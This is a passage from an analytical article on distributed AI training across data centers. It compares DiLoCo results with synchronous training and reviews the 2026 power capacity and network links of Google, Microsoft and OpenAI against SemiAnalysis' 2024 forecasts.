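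In the most realistic test, Google DeepMind trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 Gbps (Douillard, 2026). The announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo*, reports that training was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronous methods would allow, and that the model's average benchmark score was 64.1%, compared with 64.4% for synchronous training.

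It also compares the two methods in a simulation with frequent hardware failures, in which the new method spent 88% of its time on useful work and synchronous training spent 27%. That baseline is weak, because in the technical paper synchronous training reached 58% with 1.2 million simulated chips when it could continue on the chips that still worked.

In *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*, however, Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025) got worse models with DiLoCo than with synchronous training. They tested it on nanochat, a small open-source language model project. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) treats poorer averaging as the downside of reduced communication. Merging is therefore still a research problem, though it is easier with DiLoCo than with Branch-Train-Merge because the copies have less time to diverge.

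The results weaken SemiAnalysis' concern about MegaScaler because Google built its asynchronous system on Pathways, as Patel and colleagues had thought possible. But the results don't show that Google has replaced MegaScaler for its largest models.

### Implications for petabit links and frontier models

If the required bandwidth grows in proportion to the number of parameters, a model with 100 trillion parameters would need 17 to 42 Tbps, given that Google used 2 to 5 Gbps for 12 billion. One good fiber pair can carry that much, which is at most about 4% of the 1 Pbps that Patel and colleagues assumed between regions. Training across regions therefore does not require petabit links, but they would let a lab with a very large model exchange everything after every step or every few steps.

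A lab might still choose to build high-capacity fiber networks. Epoch AI estimates that even a 6 Pbps network would cost little compared with the data centers it connects, and a slightly worse model could cost the lab more than the fiber.

None of these experiments combines Meta's number of GPUs with Nvidia's distance. The difficulties of scale and distance could make each other worse, because a larger cluster has more slow or broken machines and a longer link takes more time to recover from lost data. The evidence on failures is also indirect, because Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated failures among more than a million chips but ran their experiments on roughly a thousand.

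The largest uncertainty about synchronizing less often is how it affects the model's quality. Charles and colleagues (2025) found in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* that DiLoCo's results improve predictably as models grow. This is encouraging, but a model with 100 trillion parameters would be about 8,000 times larger than the one Google trained across four regions. Small differences in benchmark scores are also hard to tell from chance, and a drop in quality too small to notice at 12 billion parameters could matter in a frontier model. Training the same large model twice, once with each method, would test this directly, but few labs would pay for that or publish the result.

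## What Google, Microsoft and OpenAI built

In September 2024, Patel and colleagues wrote that Google owned the most advanced computing systems in the world and that Microsoft and OpenAI planned to overtake it. They called the difference between Google's infrastructure and its competitors' stark, but Google no longer had the largest single site. Epoch AI lists its campus in Papillion, Nebraska, as the largest AI data center by computing capacity in August 2024. Colossus 1, which Elon Musk's xAI built in Memphis, passed it on 2 September, two days before the report came out.

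Whether Microsoft and OpenAI have overtaken Google since then depends on how capacity is measured. Companies often announce the capacity they plan, which can be several times what they have running. They may also quote either IT power, which is the capacity available to the computing hardware, or facility power, which includes cooling and other overhead and is 20% to 50% higher according to Epoch AI. Unless stated otherwise, the figures below are for IT power that a site can draw now.

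Most of these power capacity figures are estimates based on satellite images, permits and visible cooling equipment. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its estimates in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a site estimated at 300 MW, that means a range of roughly 215 to 420 MW.

| Claim in September 2024 | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
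| Google has an efficiency lead from liquid cooling | Microsoft's newest sites also use liquid cooling |
| About 1 GW across four Google campuses in Iowa and Nebraska by 2026 | About 850 MW for AI, or more than 1 GW with older buildings |
| 1 GW at Google's sites around Columbus, Ohio, by the end of 2025 | About 690 MW for AI on that date, by Epoch AI's count |
| Microsoft's Wisconsin campus will be larger than all of Google's Ohio sites | Less than half their size so far, but much larger if Microsoft completes it |
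| Microsoft and OpenAI will have the first multi-gigawatt system | About 1 GW at Microsoft's two newest sites |
| Microsoft and OpenAI will train models across the country | Microsoft has built a network for this, but no frontier run over it appears to be confirmed |

### Google's campuses

Google's campuses in Council Bluffs, Omaha and Papillion are about 15 miles apart, and its Lincoln campus is about 50 miles away. The estimates below come from Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, *Google Papillion*, *Google Council Bluffs (East)* and *Google Lincoln*, and those for Ohio come from its *Google New Albany*, *Google Columbus* and *Google Lancaster*.

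| Campus | End of 2025 | Latest in 2026 | Projected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council Bluffs, eastern part | 158 MW | 237 MW | 237 MW |
| Omaha | 158 MW | 237 MW | 395 MW (2028) |
| Papillion | 237 MW | 237 MW | 237 MW |
| Lincoln | 0 MW | 141 MW | 283 MW (2027) |
| Total, Iowa and Nebraska | 553 MW | 852 MW | 1,152 MW |
| New Albany | 333 MW | 333 MW | 333 MW |
| Columbus | 216 MW | 303 MW | 386 MW (2027) |
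| Lancaster | 137 MW | 137 MW | 137 MW |
| Total, Ohio | 686 MW | 773 MW | 856 MW |

The projections are probably low because they leave out two buildings under construction in Papillion and a fifth building in New Albany that was nearly complete in May 2026.

The forecast for Iowa and Nebraska was close. The 852 MW excludes the older western part of Council Bluffs, where Patel and colleagues counted nearly 300 MW in 2024. Adding it gives about 1,150 MW, though Google uses much of that part for ordinary computing. The 852 MW figure is also uncertain because nine of the ten buildings in it have the same estimate of 79 MW, so a mistake about that design would affect all nine in the same direction. Patel and colleagues expected Lincoln to become Google's largest single site, but so far it is the smallest of the four.

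Google's Ohio sites had 686 MW at the end of 2025, or roughly 820 MW of facility power if overhead adds a fifth. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* (2026) reports a higher count from SemiAnalysis itself, which put Google's Columbus sites above 1 GW in early 2026, including about 500 MW for AI. By that count, Patel and colleagues' forecast was right about total capacity, but they had made it in a passage on Google's AI training infrastructure, and only about half of the capacity was for AI.

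The same SemiAnalysis ranking placed Google's clusters around Omaha and Columbus first and second in the world, so Microsoft had not yet overtaken Google. This doesn't show that Google has used a gigawatt for a single training run, because a company can divide a data center among many jobs, and Epoch AI describes Google DeepMind's use of most of these campuses as speculative.

### Cooling and efficiency

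Patel and colleagues began their efficiency comparison with power usage effectiveness (PUE), facility power divided by IT power. Google reported a PUE of 1.1 for 2023, while Microsoft's largest training cluster, in Arizona, had 1.223. PUE understates the difference because it counts the fans inside servers as computing equipment. Fans used at least 15% of the power in Microsoft's air-cooled servers, compared with less than 5% in liquid-cooled ones. Counting fans as overhead raises the ratio to about 1.44 for Microsoft (1.223 / 0.85) and 1.16 for Google (1.1 / 0.95). Patel and colleagues estimated that every watt for the chips required about 0.45 watts of overhead at Microsoft and 0.15 at Google.

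Microsoft has since adopted liquid cooling in Fairwater, its new design for AI data centers. *Infinite scale*, a 2025 post by Microsoft's cloud and AI chief Scott Guthrie, describes racks that draw about 140 kilowatts each and a closed loop that reuses the same water for years. Liquid cooling removes most of the server fans, but Google may still use less electricity to cool its buildings, because its cooling towers evaporate water and so let it run most of the year without chillers, while Fairwater evaporates none and needs a very large chiller plant. Microsoft's post doesn't give a PUE, so the remaining difference is hard to estimate.

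Google has also lost its advantage in building size. In 2024, a Google building had over 50% more capacity than a Microsoft building. Microsoft's Fairwater GPU buildings have about 300 MW each, nearly four times as much as one of Google's buildings in Omaha.

### Microsoft's and OpenAI's campuses

In an October 2024 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Dylan Patel said SemiAnalysis believed Microsoft was connecting five regions and had signed deals worth more than $10 billion with Lumen, Zayo and other fiber companies. Some permits already showed digging between data centers. Dylan Patel expected a single site of 1 GW in 2026 and "easily north of 2-3 gigawatts" across the five locations. He took the spending as a sign that Microsoft and OpenAI had worked out how to train across sites, but he could not say whether doing so would reduce efficiency by 20% or 50% when Dwarkesh Patel asked.

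Microsoft now has two Fairwater campuses running. The one near Atlanta has had 636 MW of power since June 2026, up from 321 MW when it opened in October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*. The one in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, has had 369 MW since April 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*. Together they have about 1 GW. Microsoft's older Arizona cluster has about 130,000 GPUs, which would add 200 to 260 MW at 1.5 to 2 kilowatts each.

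Microsoft therefore has no single 1 GW site, even if the Atlanta figure is converted to facility power. Amazon has one in New Carlisle, Indiana, where it runs 1,037 MW for Anthropic.

Patel's forecast for the total looks more accurate if the total includes Abilene, Texas, where Oracle has 824 MW for OpenAI. That brings it to about 2 GW, and Patel mentioned an Oracle project in Texas as part of the plan. But Oracle competes with Microsoft, which does not mention Abilene in its announcements about its AI network.

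Microsoft and OpenAI may not be the first to reach 2 GW. Google's two regions have about 1.6 GW in total, and Patel and colleagues thought Google could connect the two. SemiAnalysis expected SpaceX, which now runs Colossus, to have 2 GW by the end of 2026.

The Wisconsin campus has less than half the capacity of Google's Ohio sites. Epoch AI projects that the campus will reach 2,263 MW in May 2028, more than two and a half times what it projects for the Ohio sites. Patel and colleagues had warned that building the campus out would take some time.

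That date has changed since November 2025, when Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* predicted that Microsoft would finish the campus by September 2027. Sources also disagree about when the next building will open. Epoch AI expects it in February 2027, while Baxtel, a directory of data centers, gives 2028 for a second facility. In June, *Microsoft Finishes Constructing Mount Pleasant Data Center, Plans More* (Lehr, 2026) reported that work on a second data center was starting. Satellite images from May already showed a nearly complete shell, so Microsoft and Epoch AI may count buildings differently.

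The design is changing too. Lehr reported that the village board had approved up to 15 data centers. Casey (2026) reported in *Microsoft Shrinks Data Center Count, Grows Footprint In Mount Pleasant* that local planners in October backed a version with fewer buildings but more than 5.8 million square feet of space. Epoch AI made its projection before that revision.

### The pause and the loss of Abilene

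Part of the shortfall comes from a change in Microsoft's plans. From early 2023 to mid-2024, the company leased more data center space than the other large cloud companies combined. It then stopped signing new leases, according to *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed*, a later SemiAnalysis report (Ontiveros, Patel and Xie, 2025). Microsoft also dropped preliminary agreements for several gigawatts and slowed its own construction. SemiAnalysis estimates that Microsoft paused more than 3.5 GW that would have opened by 2028.

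By this account, the leasing freeze began before *Multi-Datacenter Training* came out. The free part of that report doesn't mention the freeze, and describes Microsoft and OpenAI as deep into "the most ambitious infrastructure buildout ever". SemiAnalysis says it first warned clients in December 2024.

The best-known project Microsoft lost was Stargate. In early 2024, the company was rumored to be planning a $100 billion supercomputer of that name for OpenAI. Ontiveros and colleagues believe that Microsoft meant to put it in Wisconsin, but the first Stargate contract went to Oracle, for Abilene, which they blame on Microsoft's slow construction. Oracle broke ground in May 2024 and began operating the site in September 2025, 16 months later. The Wisconsin site took 33 months from the first land clearing to operation. Power lines for a further 1.5 GW there would not be ready until at least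 mid-2027, about a year after SemiAnalysis expected Abilene to pass 1 GW.

Abilene may have missed that date, depending on whether one counts IT power or facility power. Its 824 MW of IT power in November 2026 corresponds to about 1 to 1.2 GW of facility power.

Microsoft may not have wanted all of OpenAI's business. Ontiveros and colleagues calculate that OpenAI would have accounted for almost half the revenue of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, within a few years, and at lower returns than Microsoft was used to. OpenAI instead signed contracts with Oracle, CoreWeave, Amazon, Google and others. The 2024 comparison treated Microsoft and OpenAI as a single competitor to Google, which makes much less sense now that OpenAI's computing is spread over several rival clouds.

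Microsoft has since returned to building. In October 2025 it signed a $250 billion agreement with OpenAI, which SemiAnalysis estimates at about 7 GW. In August 2026, Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos counted more than 10 GW of new commitments by Microsoft since the start of the year (*SpaceX 10GW in 2027*), for capacity that will mostly open in late 2027 and 2028. They think a key reason is the revenue Microsoft can earn by running OpenAI's models for customers. Copies of a model can answer customers' requests from different sites without exchanging gradients, so much of this capacity may never need very fast links between sites.

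### Microsoft's network between sites

Microsoft announced in November 2025 that a dedicated network, the AI WAN, connected Atlanta to Wisconsin. SiliconANGLE (2025) puts the distance at roughly 700 miles (about 1,130 km), slightly more than in Nvidia's test between Chicago and Ashburn. Light needs at least 11 milliseconds for the round trip through fiber of that length, and longer on a real cable route.

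Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* refers to 120,000 miles of dedicated fiber, some of it new and some acquired years earlier, while Guthrie's post refers to more than 120,000 new fiber miles across the United States in the previous year. Neither length is a good guide to capacity, because telecom companies usually count every strand separately. A single 700-mile cable with 170 strands would count as almost 120,000 fiber miles. Its 85 pairs of strands could carry 1.7 to 5.1 Pbps, at 20 to 60 Tbps per pair. But Microsoft's fiber is spread across the country, so the capacity between Atlanta and Wisconsin is probably much lower.

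The published bandwidth figures describe different things:

| Bandwidth | Who gave it | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 400 Tbps | Guthrie, at Microsoft's Build conference in 2025 | The AI WAN |
| Over 300 Tbps, expandable to more than 10 Pbps | Ontiveros and colleagues, November 2025 | The planned AI WAN between Microsoft's main AI regions |
| 1 Pbps | Guthrie, November 2025 | A network between neighboring buildings near Atlanta |

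Guthrie gave 400 Tbps as the capacity of the network, which has more than two sites, not of the Atlanta–Wisconsin link alone. If four equal links made up that total, each would carry 100 Tbps. It is also unclear how SemiAnalysis' figure divides among individual links, and the 10 Pbps is capacity Microsoft could add later.

The petabit figure comes from a tour of the Atlanta site in *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*, Dwarkesh Patel and Dylan Patel's interview with Microsoft's chief executive. On the tour, Guthrie said that Fairwater 4, then under construction nearby, would join Fairwater 2 on "that one petabit network". He described the AI WAN to Wisconsin as a separate connection. Epoch AI's satellite images show the second pair of Atlanta buildings on the same campus as the first, so this petabit probably covers a very short distance. It is different from the 1 Pbps that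 Dylan Patel and colleagues assumed between regions.

### Training runs that crossed sites

Google and OpenAI have both trained released models on more than one cluster at once. Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, said the company trained Gemini "across multiple sites, and multiple clusters within those sites". Google's paper on Gemini describes groups of 4,096 TPU chips that trained synchronously, both within and between data centers. Google did not disclose how far apart the data centers were, but its MegaScaler software works across campuses in the same region, which suggests the data centers were less than 100 km apart.

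OpenAI confirmed that it trained GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, on several clusters, but didn't say how far apart they were. They may have been close together, as they were when Meta trained Llama 4. Microsoft had completed a building of H100 GPUs for OpenAI in Arizona in 2023 and added a separate building of H200s in 2024. OpenAI also co-wrote a paper on power management that mentions synchronous jobs in "multiple datacenters in the same grid", but a grid can cover one city or several states.

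In *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, Microsoft describes a more ambitious system, in which Fairwater sites in different states can work on one synchronous training job and could train models with hundreds of trillions of parameters. Nadella said of the connection to Wisconsin that "you literally run a training job" across all the sites.

When Microsoft made these statements, the Wisconsin campus was about five months from opening. In the same article, Azure's chief technology officer, Mark Russinovich, said of the need to train across regions that "nobody's really run into that problem yet". The statements therefore describe what Microsoft designed the network to do, and are not evidence that anyone had trained a frontier model over it.

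Both campuses have been running since April 2026, but apparently no one has publicly confirmed a frontier training run across the two. Labs seldom disclose where they train, so this is only weak evidence that none has taken place. Epoch AI lists OpenAI only as a likely user of the two sites. Nadella expected Microsoft to also use the machines to generate training data and serve customers, and SiliconANGLE names Mistral and xAI among the companies that the Atlanta site would supply.
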